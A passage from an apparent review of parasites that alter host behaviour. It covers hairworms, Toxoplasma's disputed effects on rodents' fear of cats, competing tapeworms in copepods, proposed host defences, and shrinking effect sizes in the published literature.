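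If a mature hairworm gets its host into water, any immature hairworms in the same insect probably die. Dowle and colleagues collected worms from 23 infected cave wētā, flightless relatives of crickets that live in New Zealand. Ten of the wētā contained more than one worm, and one had nine. Some had both mature and immature worms. Nobody knows whether an immature worm can keep the host out of the water for longer.

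Coates and colleagues put infected crickets in water to make the worms leave, then compared the survivors' blood with that of infected and uninfected crickets. Infection had raised the levels of four proteins connected with immunity and lowered four that help digest carbohydrates. After the worm left, both groups of proteins returned to roughly normal. Proteins that go into egg yolk stayed low, although the survivors seemed to contain more eggs than crickets that still had worms. Only three crickets had released a worm, too few to establish whether survivors also go back to avoiding water.

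## Toxoplasma in rodents and other mammals: a disputed case

Apart from the killifish, nearly all the hosts described so far are insects. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, infects mammals and birds. In many experiments, infection changes how rodents behave, but biologists disagree about what causes the change and whether it is specific to cats or part of a general loss of caution. Popular accounts say the parasite makes rats and mice seek out the smell of the cats that will eat them, and the American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* describes the rodents' brains as "hijacked". If that were right, something with no nervous system would be steering an animal that can learn, remember places and compete for social rank.

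### Why the parasite needs a cat

*Toxoplasma* reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats, wild or domestic. An infected cat sheds large numbers of oocysts in its faeces. These tough capsules survive in soil and water. When a rat swallows some, the parasite multiplies quickly and spreads through the body until the immune system contains it. The remaining parasites settle inside long-lived cells, mostly in the brain and muscles, and form cysts that can last for the rest of the rat's life. The cycle starts again if a cat eats the rat.

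But the parasite can persist without cats for a long time. It passes from one animal to another when a predator or scavenger eats infected flesh, and from a mother to her unborn young. Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, describes an outdoor colony of rats that had had no direct contact with cats for about three years. Around 35% of them had antibodies to *Toxoplasma*, the same share as among wild rats in the area. According to Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, the parasite benefits from entering a cat because sex lets it mix its genes and the oocysts can infect grazing animals, which don't eat meat.

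### Rats that stop avoiding cat urine

Laboratory rats avoid cat urine even if their ancestors haven't met a cat for hundreds of generations. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), tested whether infection changes this. They put rats in outdoor pens two metres square, with a nest box in each corner. One box smelled of the rat's own bedding, one of fresh wood chips and water, one of cat urine, and one of rabbit urine, as a harmless mammal's smell for comparison. The researchers moved the smells around between tests and filmed each rat for ten hours a night. They scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected.

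Uninfected rats strongly avoided the corner with cat urine, and infected rats didn't. In Webster's later account, the infected rats were significantly attracted to it, but in the original summary, aversion became attraction only "in some cases". The difference matters because a parasite could remove an aversion by weakening an existing response, whereas attraction seems to require a new one.

Rats suit this experiment because *Toxoplasma* rarely makes them visibly ill. Illness could still affect them in less obvious ways, so the researchers looked for changes in behaviour that wouldn't help the parasite. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald had earlier studied 36 rats in a large enclosure. They reported in *Parasite-altered behaviour* that infection had no effect on social status or mating success, although a sick rat should do worse at both because they depend on hard competition.

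### The evidence that only cats are affected

In 2007, Ajai Vyas and colleagues tested infected rats for several kinds of fear. Live Science's *Bizarre Human Brain Parasite Precisely Alters Fear* reports that the rats became mildly attracted to bobcat urine but were as afraid of open spaces as uninfected rats. They also reacted normally to sounds that warned of a mild electric shock and were just as wary of food with the unfamiliar smell of coriander. Vyas concluded that the parasite affects fear of cat odours with "almost surgical precision".

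Other experiments with unfamiliar things are hard to reconcile with such precision. In the 36-rat colony, infected rats explored new things more than uninfected rats did. Webster, Brunton and MacDonald, in *Effect of Toxoplasma gondii upon neophobic behaviour in wild brown rats*, found that infected rats were less wary of new things in three of four groups. Those wild rats had caught the parasite naturally, so rats that were already less wary may have been more likely to catch it.

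Webster also says that infection doesn't alter rats' responses to the smell of other predators (dogs, mink and foxes). The evidence for mink is direct, but the study she cites for dogs used mice, and the one for foxes seems to be about how uninfected rats respond to a fox odour. *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* did compare cat and dog urine in rats. The infected rats spent about 40% more time near the cat urine, but the spread in the data was larger than the difference.

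Rats may not respond to all signs of a cat in the same way. *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans* (Johnson and Koshy, 2020) reviews a study in which infected rats were less afraid of cat urine but had a normal fear of the smell of cat fur. Urine shows that a cat has been somewhere, while the smell of fur may be a better sign that a cat is close. A rat that ignores urine but flees from the smell of fur might enter a cat's territory more often, but it would still have some protection there.

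### Defence and sexual arousal in the brain

House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains*, looked for the source of the attraction. They exposed infected and uninfected male rats for 20 minutes to either a towel with bobcat urine or a female in heat behind a perforated divider. They examined the rats' brains for a protein that nerve cells make after being active. Each group had seven to nine rats.

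In uninfected rats, cat urine activated a part of the hypothalamus that produces defensive behaviour, and a female rat activated a part of the medial amygdala that promotes sexual approach. The two pathways run close together. In infected rats, cat urine raised activity in the sexual-approach area to about the level that a female produced in uninfected rats.

The result is suggestive, but the defence area was also more active in infected rats than in uninfected ones, both with cat urine and with the female. Infection therefore doesn't seem to stop the rat's defensive response, and House and colleagues propose that it adds a competing attraction. They didn't test another predator's urine or any unfamiliar smell, so the experiment can't show that the change is specific to cats. The sexual area also responds to other social smells, and its activity alone doesn't prove that the rats approached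 the urine because they were sexually aroused.

### Mice that become less cautious in general

In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) gave infected male mice a much wider set of tests and found changes in most of the tests. The infected mice spent more time on the open arms of a raised maze, where a mouse normally feels exposed. When an experimenter put a gloved hand in the cage, uninfected mice kept away or tried to bury it, while infected mice quickly touched and explored it.

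The researchers also placed an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, in the open part of a two-chamber box. Uninfected mice stayed in the hiding place. Infected mice were more willing to enter the chamber with the rat, although *Toxoplasma* can't reproduce sexually in a rat. In another test, the mice could choose between chambers that smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own bedding. Infected mice spent more time than uninfected ones with the fox and guinea pig smells, but weren't particularly attracted to the bobcat smell.

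Boillat and colleagues think the likely cause is inflammation, the immune system's continuing response to parasites in the brain. Mice with more cysts explored more and spent more time on the open arms. Mice whose blood contained more interferon gamma, a signal the immune system releases during infection, spent less time in the chamber with their own bedding. The cysts were scattered, mostly through the cortex, and weren't concentrated in areas that process fear of predators. Mice infected with altered strains that formed few cysts behaved much more like uninfected mice.

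Two other findings support this explanation. Johnson and Koshy describe experiments in which guanabenz, a drug that reduces inflammation, reversed the hyperactivity of infected mice, even in a strain in which it didn't reduce the cysts. Boillat and colleagues cite a study of *Eimeria vermiformis*, a gut parasite of mice that needs no second host and so would gain nothing from a predator eating the mouse. It too made mice less inclined to avoid predators, so an infection can reduce fear without any selection for getting the host eaten.

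Boillat and colleagues say that their findings "refute the myth" of a selective loss of fear of cats. The test with the anaesthetised rat is good evidence that these mice had lost more than their fear of cats. The test with four smells is less convincing because the uninfected mice weren't particularly afraid of the bobcat smell, so infection had little fear to remove. When bobcat urine was the only predator smell present, infected mice were clearly attracted to it. Neither the number of cysts nor the level of interferon gamma predicted how long a mouse spent near the bobcat smell, so inflammation explains the general boldness better than the response to cats. A mouse with more cysts also contains more of whatever the parasite secretes, and Boillat and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of these secretions from those of inflammation.

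They also don't reject manipulation. A mouse that is careless around every predator is easier for a cat to catch, and if another animal eats it instead, the parasite can often survive in that animal.

### What the inflammation account leaves unexplained

If continuing inflammation caused the loss of fear, the fear should return once the infection cleared. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, infected ten mice with a weakened strain lacking the genes that make the parasite deadly to mice. They tracked each mouse's position for an hour in a cage with bobcat urine at one end, and repeated the test with rabbit urine. The infected mice had lost their aversion to bobcat urine at three weeks and had not regained it at four months. By then, the researchers could detect neither the parasite nor any inflammation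 in the mice's brains.

*Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (Tong, Pavey and colleagues, 2021), a review that Vyas co-wrote, treats this result as evidence against the inflammation account. Johnson and Koshy think the result fits that account, because the weakened strain caused inflammation in the first three weeks, which could have changed the brain permanently. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that cysts must keep acting on the brain. The experiment is also a weak test of specificity, since rabbit urine was the only other smell.

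If the effect does last without the parasite, it is an extreme case of open-loop control. The jewel wasp's venom wears off within about a week, whereas these mice had not recovered months after the parasite became undetectable.

The other reply comes from rats. Infection removes chemical tags called methyl groups from the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule, in the medial amygdala, and the cells there make more vasopressin. Tong and colleagues report that blocking local molecular changes of this kind restored the rats' aversion to cat odour, although the treatment probably didn't affect the number of cysts. This is good evidence that the loss of fear requires a change in one small region, the same one where House and colleagues found unusual activity. But the parasite might cause that change directly, or inflammation might, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

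Hormones may be part of the same process. According to Tong and colleagues, infection raises testosterone in male rats, castration prevents the change in behaviour, and testosterone put into the brain reproduces it. But infected females also lose their fear, and nobody has explained how.

A more direct explanation involves dopamine, the chemical through which the jewel wasp's venom makes a cockroach groom. *Toxoplasma* has two genes for enzymes that could help make dopamine, and haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, prevented infected rats from losing their fear. But in three mouse studies, deleting one of the two genes did not affect the changes that infection caused in behaviour or brain chemistry. Johnson and Koshy reject the idea. Webster thinks it is too early to do so, partly because of her group's unpublished experiments with rats. As of 2021, nobody had identified a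 parasite gene that causes the change in behaviour, though researchers have found one for some climbing caterpillars.

### Why experiments disagree

Tong and colleagues suggest that specific effects appear in rats infected with mild strains of the parasite, and broad effects in inbred mice infected with virulent ones. They count the 2020 mouse study by Boillat and colleagues as an example of the second kind. But that study used a type II strain, the same general type that produced specific effects in rats, so strain type can't be the whole explanation. The host species may matter more, since type II strains often leave mice with many cysts and a lot of inflammation, while rats stay fairly healthy.

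Small differences in circumstances can even reverse the effect. Abdulai-Saiku, Hegde and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals*, were testing infected female rats in Singapore when builders started work across the road. In the first of two experiments, infected rats seemed to avoid bobcat urine more than uninfected rats did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the second, with 19 rats, the difference was significant. Of the time rats spent near either bobcat urine or a vanilla smell, the share spent near the urine was about 16 percentage points lower in infected rats. After the building work ended, infected rats in the same laboratory again showed the usual loss of fear.

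The experiments were small, and the researchers can't be sure that the building work was responsible. They heard no change in noise, so they suspect vibration or sound outside the range of human hearing. If they are right, a disturbance unrelated to cats can reverse the parasite's effect, to the parasite's disadvantage. Wild rats live with far more disturbance than laboratory rats.

### Hyenas, wolves and chimpanzees

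Biologists have also linked *Toxoplasma* to risky behaviour in larger wild mammals. *The 'Mind Control' Cat Parasite Manipulating You May Have a Simple Explanation* (Starr, 2026) summarises three of these studies. Infected hyena cubs approached lions more closely, and lions were more likely to kill infected hyenas. Infected wolves in Yellowstone National Park were more likely to leave their pack and to become pack leaders. Infected chimpanzees were less averse to the urine of leopards, which hunt them, but their response to the urine of other big cats was less clear.

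Andrew Davinack, a zoologist at Wheaton College in Massachusetts, argued in a 2026 commentary that bold behavior may be a cause of infection rather than a result of it. Animals that roam widely and take risks may meet the parasite more often, which he calls "ecological sorting". His best example is the wolves, because those whose territories overlapped more with cougars' were more likely to be infected. A wolf that was inclined to roam could have picked up the parasite from cougars. The Yellowstone researchers had allowed for age, sex, social status and territory, but they couldn't establish whether the infection or the boldness came first. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same animals from before they became infected.

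His argument applies less well to the chimpanzees, because general boldness wouldn't obviously make an animal less averse to leopards alone. It also doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers chose which rodents to infect. Davinack finds those experiments persuasive, partly because he thinks the loss of fear is specific to cats, which Boillat and colleagues dispute.

Illness could also explain the behavior of the wild animals. Webster cites a study of sea otters in California in which those with moderate to severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times as likely as uninfected otters to be attacked by sharks. The parasite can't reproduce sexually in a shark, so this looks like an effect of brain damage. Infected hyenas that die near lions might also be ill.

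### People

People catch the parasite by eating undercooked meat or swallowing oocysts, and about a third of the world's population has antibodies to it. Cats very rarely eat people, so any effect on human behaviour is probably a by-product of how the parasite affects other animals.

In one of the larger datasets, from a US national health survey, 4,178 people aged 20 to 59 took tests of mental performance. About 19% had antibodies to Toxoplasma. Johnson and Koshy report that these people initially appeared to do somewhat worse, but that the association shrank when researchers adjusted for other differences, and had more to do with income, social position and immigration status.

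The association with schizophrenia is better supported. A meta-analysis that included 42 studies of schizophrenia found that the odds of having the condition were 1.81 times as high in people with antibodies to *Toxoplasma*. Correcting for age and for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered the figure to 1.43. For comparison, Johnson and Koshy give 2.93 for cannabis use. These studies can't rule out that people with schizophrenia are more likely to catch the parasite, and countries with more *Toxoplasma* don't have more schizophrenia.

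### Weaker than the control of insects?

Experiments have shown that *Toxoplasma* can change a rodent's response to cat urine, in some cases for months, but not that this change leads cats to eat more infected rodents. Tong and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody knew whether cats were more likely to eat infected rodents than uninfected ones, so the benefit to the parasite, which the definition of manipulation requires, was still an assumption. The evidence for such a benefit is stronger for the killifish fluke, because birds in the field experiment were more likely to eat infected fish.

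The effect on rodents is also less precise than the strongest effects on insects. Every infected cricket that interacted with the water in the maze entered it, and stung cockroaches hardly ever ran from a touch. An infected rat spends more of its night near a smell it would normally avoid, but otherwise eats, competes and mates as usual. Control of insects isn't always precise either. The fly-killing fungus mostly makes flies run more. A mouse that becomes less cautious about everything may be a similar case, in which a broad change is good enough for the parasite.

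The shortage of documented manipulation in mammals doesn't show that a mammal's brain is harder to control than an insect's. A hairworm whose host never reaches water leaves no offspring, whereas *Toxoplasma* can live in almost any warm-blooded animal and spread between them without a cat. Selection for steering rats towards cats is therefore probably weaker, and it acts on a parasite that must also survive in sheep, birds and many other hosts. Webster names rabies as the notable exception among mammals. The rabies virus spreads through bites, so it depends much more directly on its host's behaviour.

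## Tapeworms with opposed interests, and hosts that resist

Selection can strengthen a parasite's control over its host only if some parasites manipulate more strongly than others and their offspring inherit the difference. Testing this requires breeding the parasite for several generations, which is hard with most of the species described so far. Biologists have done it with *Schistocephalus solidus*, a tapeworm that lives in three hosts in turn. They have also used this worm to find out what happens when two parasites in one animal need it to behave in opposite ways.

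The worm's first host is a copepod, a tiny crustacean. A three-spined stickleback, a small fish, eats the copepod, and the worm breeds after a bird eats the fish. For about the first eleven days, the worm can't infect a stickleback and dies if one eats the copepod, so it benefits from a host that stays still when danger is near. Once the worm can infect a stickleback, it needs one to eat the copepod, so it benefits from a host that moves around.

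### Two worms in one copepod

Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, gave laboratory-bred copepods one or two worms on the first day of the experiment, a week later, or on both days. The worms' needs conflicted between days 13 and 17, when the first worms were mature and the later ones were still young. Copepods normally move less after a predator attacks and misses. Hafer and Milinski imitated such an attack by dropping a plate of copepods three millimetres, then recorded whether each animal moved in each two-second interval over about a minute.

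A young worm on its own made its copepod clearly less active than uninfected copepods. When the worm matured, the copepod's activity rose again, but not measurably above that of uninfected copepods. Copepods with one young and one mature worm behaved like those with only a mature worm. If each worm had had the same effect as it did alone, the copepods' activity should have been somewhere in between.

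Mature worms are larger, which might have given them an advantage. Hafer and Milinski therefore ran a second experiment in which some copepods carried one mature worm and two young ones, because two young worms have about the same volume as a mature one. The young worms still had no detectable effect. Both experiments used small groups, so the tests could have missed a weak effect from the young worms. The first had 147 copepods in six groups, including 18 with one worm of each age, and the second had 111 in five groups. But copepods with worms of both ages were significantly more active than those with only young worms, so the mature worm cancelled at least part of the suppression and perhaps all of it.

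Worms with the same needs can add to each other's effect. Copepods with two mature worms were more active than those with one, although in each comparison the difference was significant on only one day. But two young worms suppressed activity no more than one did. Hafer and Milinski suggest that a copepod that moved even less might not eat enough for its worms to mature.

Surprisingly, the mature worm prevails even though it has less at stake. A worm that reaches the fish late can still breed, while one that gets there too early always dies. The mature worm may prevail because it has to end its own earlier suppression of the host. If it does this by releasing a substance into the copepod, that substance could also block a younger worm's suppression.

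Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, found some support for this by pairing the tapeworm with a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, that also passes from copepods to fish. A mature roundworm completely cancelled the effect of a young tapeworm, but a mature tapeworm only partly cancelled the effect of a young roundworm, leaving the copepods' activity intermediate. The roundworm is the stronger manipulator. If both species suppress activity in a similar way, whatever a mature worm does to end its own suppression would also work against the other species. Neither would need a special means of defeating rivals, which selection would have had few chances to produce because tapeworms seldom share a copepod. But biologists know very little about how either worm affects a copepod, so this explanation is still a guess.

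Hafer, who now publishes as Nina Hafer-Hahmann, later looked for the same pattern in other species. Her paper *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (2026) combined 207 studies of worms that need their next host to eat their current one. Mature worms made their hosts more exposed to predators by an average of 0.72 standard deviations, a unit based on how much hosts ordinarily vary. That would make a typical infected host more exposed than about three-quarters of uninfected ones. The figure was 0.08 for young worms, which she couldn't distinguish from zero, and 0.74 for hosts with worms of both ages. So the mature worm usually determines what the host does, but in many species the young worm offers little opposition.

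Small studies reported larger effects, which suggests that weak results often go unpublished, so she adjusted the averages. Mature worms had a smaller effect in hosts that researchers infected (0.47) than in hosts that caught the worms in the wild (0.85). The killifish experiments differed in the same direction.

### Breeding the worm and breeding the host

In one of two selection experiments published in 2019, Hafer-Hahmann bred the tapeworm for stronger or weaker manipulation over three generations. According to *Evolutionary nightmare* (Schnydrig, 2019), a news article from the Swiss research institute Eawag, she filmed infected copepods reacting to a disturbance and picked out the most and least active ones. She raised the worms from each group to adulthood and fed their larvae to new copepods. The difference in activity between the two groups of copepods grew with every generation. She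 had selected only the worms, so this is good evidence that worms inherit the ability to manipulate. The result also makes the copepod's activity an extended phenotype in Dawkins's sense, which biologists have rarely shown so directly.

*Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation* (2019) reports that stronger manipulation had no obvious disadvantage for the worms. If so, it is unclear why selection hasn't already made all of them manipulate more strongly. An active copepod may attract predators that the worm can't infect, a disadvantage that might not show up in a laboratory. Some theoretical models predict that this limits manipulation, but in the 2026 analysis Hafer-Hahmann found no clear link between predation pressure and the strength of manipulation.

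In the other experiment, *Behavior out of control* (2019), she bred the copepods and took the worms in every generation from the same unselected stock. For each infected male, she measured the share of time it spent moving after a simulated attack, first when its worm was young and again when the worm was mature. A large rise meant that the worm had a large effect. She bred "susceptible" lines from the males with the largest rises, "resistant" lines from those with the smallest, and control lines from males picked at random. She kept three separate populations of each line for three generations and analysed 1,517 copepods. Selection was strong. In the first round, the rise was 26 percentage points above average in the males chosen for the susceptible lines and 30 points below average in those chosen for the resistant lines.

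The susceptible lines came to show larger rises in activity than the resistant ones, but neither differed significantly from the controls. The difference between the lines also seems to have come at least partly from general activity, since copepods from susceptible lines were more active even without worms. A young worm reduces a copepod's activity to a low level however active the animal naturally is, so a naturally active copepod shows a larger rise when the worm matures. Hafer-Hahmann had therefore partly bred copepods for general activity. She concludes that copepods can't evolve resistance quickly. But the differences in activity between uninfected copepods shrank in later generations, and she thinks real resistance might appear with more time.

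Over the same number of generations, selection changed the worm's ability to manipulate but hardly changed the copepod's ability to resist. A response was harder to produce in the copepods because Hafer-Hahmann could choose only the fathers, which roughly halves the effect of selection. Female copepods are too opaque to check reliably for worms.

Hosts do seem to evolve some resistance in nature. Hafer-Hahmann cites a comparison in which parasitic worms manipulated gammarids (small shrimp-like crustaceans) less if the gammarids came from populations with a history of living alongside the worms. Cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, are a better-studied example, although they exploit their hosts through the senses and not from inside the body. *Host manipulation by parasites* (Cloutier, 2013), a review of the book of that name, reports that the birds best at telling cuckoo eggs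 from their own are those whose cuckoos lay the closest imitations. This pattern would be expected if hosts and cuckoos had evolved in response to each other.

### Are brains built to resist manipulation?

The psychologist Marco Del Giudice makes a much broader claim about hosts in *Invisible Designers* (2019). He argues that parasites have been manipulating animals for hundreds of millions of years, so nervous systems should contain defences that evolved in response. He sorts the possible defences into four classes and acknowledges that many of his proposals are speculative.

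The simplest defence is to keep parasites and their chemicals out of the brain. The blood-brain barrier does this in vertebrates and insects, and in mammals it also moves dopamine and some other signalling chemicals out of the brain. Defences that restrict access have the most direct evidence of any class, although some parasites, such as the one that causes sleeping sickness, get past the barrier. But the barrier also protects against poisons and ordinary infections, so its existence doesn't show that manipulation played any part in its evolution. Decoys can also restrict access. Some human immune cells carry a molecule that resembles one that bacteria attach to, and they engulf bacteria that bind to it. The idea that brain cells carry decoys against manipulating parasites is conjecture.

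Hosts might also make their signals take more energy to imitate. If nerve cells responded only to large amounts of a chemical, a large host could make enough of it more easily than a tiny parasite could. Del Giudice points out that most parasites don't supply signalling chemicals, but change how much the host makes or how fast it breaks them down. The jewel wasp does inject dopamine, but it isn't much smaller than a cockroach. This pattern fits his argument, but parasites would save energy by using the host's own chemicals even if hosts had never made signalling take more energy.

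Some signals may be harmful to produce because they are toxic. Dopamine breaks down into substances that damage cells, and several neuropeptides kill microbes. These properties are well established, but the idea that animals came to use these molecules as signals because they are toxic is conjecture.

The third class of defence is to use complex signals. A signal that combines several chemicals, or that works only in pulses, is harder to imitate than a steady dose of one chemical. For example, pulses of gonadotropin-releasing hormone stimulate the reproductive system, but a constant high level shuts it down. Del Giudice cites a mathematical model of the immune system in which parasites took much longer to evolve a working imitation as signals became more elaborate, in some cases exponentially longer. He argues that the same logic applies to nerves and hormones.

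He also compares gammarids with rodents. Injecting serotonin into gammarids reproduces all the behavioural changes that certain worms cause. Raising dopamine in rodents doesn't reproduce the loss of fear that *Toxoplasma* causes, and may even make the rodents more cautious. He takes this as a sign that the rodent's signals are harder to imitate. But the result would be just as likely if *Toxoplasma* doesn't work through dopamine, and whether it does is still disputed. Pulses and combinations of chemicals also have other uses, such as carrying more information. His most speculative proposal in this class is that each animal uses a slightly different chemical code, so a parasite that adapts to one host becomes less suited to the next.

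The fourth class consists of ways to keep behaviour normal after a parasite has got through. One is to have backups. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has three types of nerve cell for avoiding heat, and it can still avoid heat damage after losing one. Another is negative feedback, which brings the level of a chemical back towards normal after it rises or falls. Both are common, but they also protect against injuries and ordinary faults. No direct evidence supports his more specific suggestion that brains can detect manipulation and respond to it.

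A host species could also evolve to offset the effects of a very common parasite in advance. If the parasite raised serotonin, for example, the host might evolve a lower normal level. Hafer-Hahmann thinks the change in her copepods' general activity fits this idea. But a host adapted this way would behave less suitably when uninfected.

Del Giudice suggests that one way to test his argument is to breed short-lived hosts for resistance. Hafer-Hahmann had done this with copepods a few months earlier, but three generations are too few to count against defences that may have taken millions of years to evolve. Still, nobody has yet shown that any feature of a brain evolved because it prevents manipulation.

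### Why resistance may not pay

A defence against a parasite spreads only if it saves more offspring than it loses. It reduces the number of offspring for every animal that has it, but helps only those that get infected. Suppose a parasite infects one host in a hundred and stops it from having any offspring, and a defence would save half of those offspring. The defence would spread only if it otherwise reduced the number of offspring by less than half a percent.

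*S. solidus* is usually rare in copepods, so most copepods would never use a defence against it, but every worm has to get from a copepod into a fish. Selection in the wild should therefore act much more strongly on the worm's ability to manipulate than on the copepod's ability to resist. If resistance has seldom mattered in the wild, the copepods may have had little inherited variation in it for Hafer-Hahmann to select, which could explain why they responded so little in the laboratory. Rarity can't explain the weak response directly, because she chose the fathers from infected animals.

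Selection is also weak when the host has little left to lose, as in Del Giudice's example of a host that dies only after it has reproduced. The same applies when an infection has already ended the host's chances of reproducing. A fly in the last hours of an *Entomophthora* infection will die whether or not it runs, so resisting the urge to run wouldn't give it more offspring. Selection can still favour flies that avoid or survive the infection, much as it can favour cockroaches that kick a wasp away before it stings. Hafer and Milinski similarly reason that a young tapeworm gains nothing by resisting if a copepod with a mature worm nearly always dies before the younger worm is ready.

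Social insects are a special case because their workers rarely reproduce. Del Giudice expects them to have weaker defences against a parasite that kills a few workers but doesn't spread through the colony. The ants that live for years with tapeworms fit this prediction, since infection seems to harm their colonies little. As a better test, he proposes comparing related species that differ in how social they are.

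Defences also take energy and nerve cells, which small animals have little of. Del Giudice thinks this helps explain why the most elaborate manipulation occurs in insects, small crustaceans and snails. Larger, warmer brains can support more layers of protection, and he suggests that the human brain may be too well defended for parasites to control. He acknowledges that rabies is the main evidence against this. The virus produces a coordinated set of changes in people, including agitation, heavy salivation and fear of water, even though people almost never pass it on to one another.

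## What the parasite cases have in common, and why so little input can be enough

The parasites described so far act on very different hosts, but most change only one or two things the host does. The table gives the best available figure for each parasite. Few of these figures are true success rates, because biologists have rarely followed hosts through to the outcome the parasite needs.

| Controller and host | Control point | Behaviour changed | How long it lasts | Best figure for success | Main failure |
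|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewel wasp, cockroach | Central complex and subesophageal ganglion | Rarely starts to walk | 3–7 days | Stung cockroaches failed to flee a touch in 26 of 29 trials | 21 of 55 cockroaches avoided a sting for three minutes |
| *Entomophthora* fungus, fly | Probably brain cells that control hormone glands | Burst of running, which tends to take it upwards | About 2.5 hours | Average speed rises almost fivefold | No burst without sugar; mostly fails at 28°C |
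| *Ophiocordyceps* fungus, ant | Unknown | Bites a leaf or twig and stays there | Until death and beyond | All 16 recorded bites came close to noon | Kills one related ant species without making it bite |
| Baculoviruses, caterpillar | Unknown | Climbs and stays up | Until death | No rate; deleting one gene disrupts climbing in gypsy moths | Caterpillar may die before the climbing stage |
| Lancet fluke, ant | Probably subesophageal ganglion | Bites onto a plant in cool conditions | Usually overnight, then again on later days | 29 of 30 biting ants were still in place next morning | Only 39 of 70 ants bit again in cold chambers |
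| *Anomotaenia* tapeworm, ant | Unknown | Stays idle in the nest | Years | 52 of 98 infected workers were alive after three years, and none of 285 uninfected ones | Colonies with a larger infected share survive less well |
| Hairworms, cricket or mantis | Unknown; in mantises, something that affects the response to polarised light | Enters water | At least until the worm leaves | Every infected cricket that interacted with water got in | Mantises walk onto asphalt |
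| *Toxoplasma*, rat or mouse | Medial amygdala in rats; disputed | Loses fear of cat urine, and often of other dangers | Months | Infected mice still didn't avoid bobcat urine after four months | Effect reversed in one laboratory, perhaps because of building work |
| *Schistocephalus* tapeworm, copepod | Unknown | Moves less, then more when the worm matures | Days | No rate; young worms clearly reduce activity | An older worm overrides a younger one |
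| *Euhaplorchis* fluke, killifish | Probably the surface of the brain | Flashes near the surface | Unknown | Birds ate infected fish at an estimated 10–30 times the usual rate | Conspicuous behaviour rose only 1.8-fold after laboratory infection |

In most rows the host already had the behaviour, and the parasite changes its timing or amount. Gypsy moth caterpillars climb every night whether or not they carry a virus, and a healthy fly will run around at midday if researchers activate the right nerve cells. The crypt-keeper wasp, *Euderus set*, may need to do even less. Its host is another wasp, which grows up inside an oak stem and has to dig its way out, and the parasite perhaps only has to stop it partway. According to Libersat and colleagues, an infected host digs the exit hole as usual, but then plugs it with its own head and dies. The parasite leaves through the dead host's head instead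 of digging its own exit.

Some behaviour is harder to describe in this way. The carpenter ants that *Ophiocordyceps* infects in Thailand don't bite leaves when they are healthy. When a *Glyptapanteles* wasp parasitises a caterpillar, up to 80 larvae leave the caterpillar after about two weeks and pupate, while one or two stay inside. The caterpillar then snaps its upper body back and forth, which drives predators away from the pupae. Uninfected caterpillars don't do this. Libersat and colleagues think this aggression must come from the caterpillar's normal repertoire. They are probably right, but almost any new behaviour consists of old movements, so the claim is only informative if a healthy animal does much the same thing in other circumstances. The running flies meet that condition better than the biting ants do.

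Few of the parasites seem to correct the host's course. The jewel wasp does, but it has its own brain and legs. Some worms reverse their effect on the host as they mature, but this follows their own development and doesn't require them to detect anything about the host's behaviour. The reversal can also be incomplete. Rigaud, Balourdet and Bauer (2023) found in *Time-course of antipredator behavioral changes induced by the helminth Pomphorhynchus laevis* that its timing differed between behaviours in the same freshwater shrimp.

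In Hafer-Hahmann's analysis of 207 studies, worms changed their hosts by an average of 0.63 standard deviations when the host could detect a suitable predator, but by only 0.29 when it could detect no predator. The worm may weaken the host's reaction to predators, which can be observed only when there is a predator to react to. It could also control the host more actively, by detecting the predator and responding, but that explanation is more complicated. The average was 0.47 with predators that the worms can't infect, so there is little sign of precise targeting.

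### Effects that shrank as the field grew

The table is biased toward striking cases because those attract the most research. Poulin and Maure (2015) observed that researchers studying host manipulation were concentrating on a few species and increasingly neglecting some basic principles of sound experiments.

In *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, Poulin (2000) collected 137 comparisons of infected and uninfected hosts from 30 studies, most of them published between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. Later comparisons tended to report smaller differences. The correlation was −0.32, on a scale where 0 means no trend and −1 means that every later result was smaller than the one before.

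The decline was clear only for parasites that need a predator to eat their host, the ones that should benefit from changing the host's behaviour. When Poulin used one average per study, the correlation was −0.54 across the 20 studies of these parasites. Across the ten studies of other parasites it was −0.23, which wasn't statistically significant. He also examined 14 estimates of how much more often predators caught infected hosts, and those shrank over time too.

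Poulin suggested two main explanations for the decline. One is that early researchers had mostly studied thorny-headed worms, or acanthocephalans, which live in invertebrates when young and in vertebrates as adults. These worms have unusually dramatic effects on their hosts, so work on other parasites was likely to find smaller ones. This fits the 14 predation estimates well, since five of the first six came from thorny-headed worms but only one of the last eight did. It can't fully explain the decline in the behavioural comparisons, because the effects also shrank among thorny-headed worms alone.

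His other explanation is publication bias. While the idea of manipulation was new and popular, researchers and journals may have preferred results that supported it, and weaker results became easier to publish once critics had raised doubts. The lack of a clear decline among parasites that gain nothing from manipulation also supports this explanation, although ten studies are too few to rule one out. Poulin accepted that manipulation exists but doubted that its effects were as large as published.

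Later analyses support that position. *Magnitude and direction of parasite-induced phenotypic alterations* (Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues, 2020) combined 279 estimates from 81 studies of 13 species of thorny-headed worm. Once the worms could infect their final host, they changed their current host in the direction that favours transmission, but the average change was only "moderate". Some of the largest changes were in what the host approached or avoided and how it responded to stimuli. So even the parasites that made the idea famous have smaller average effects than the best-known examples suggest.

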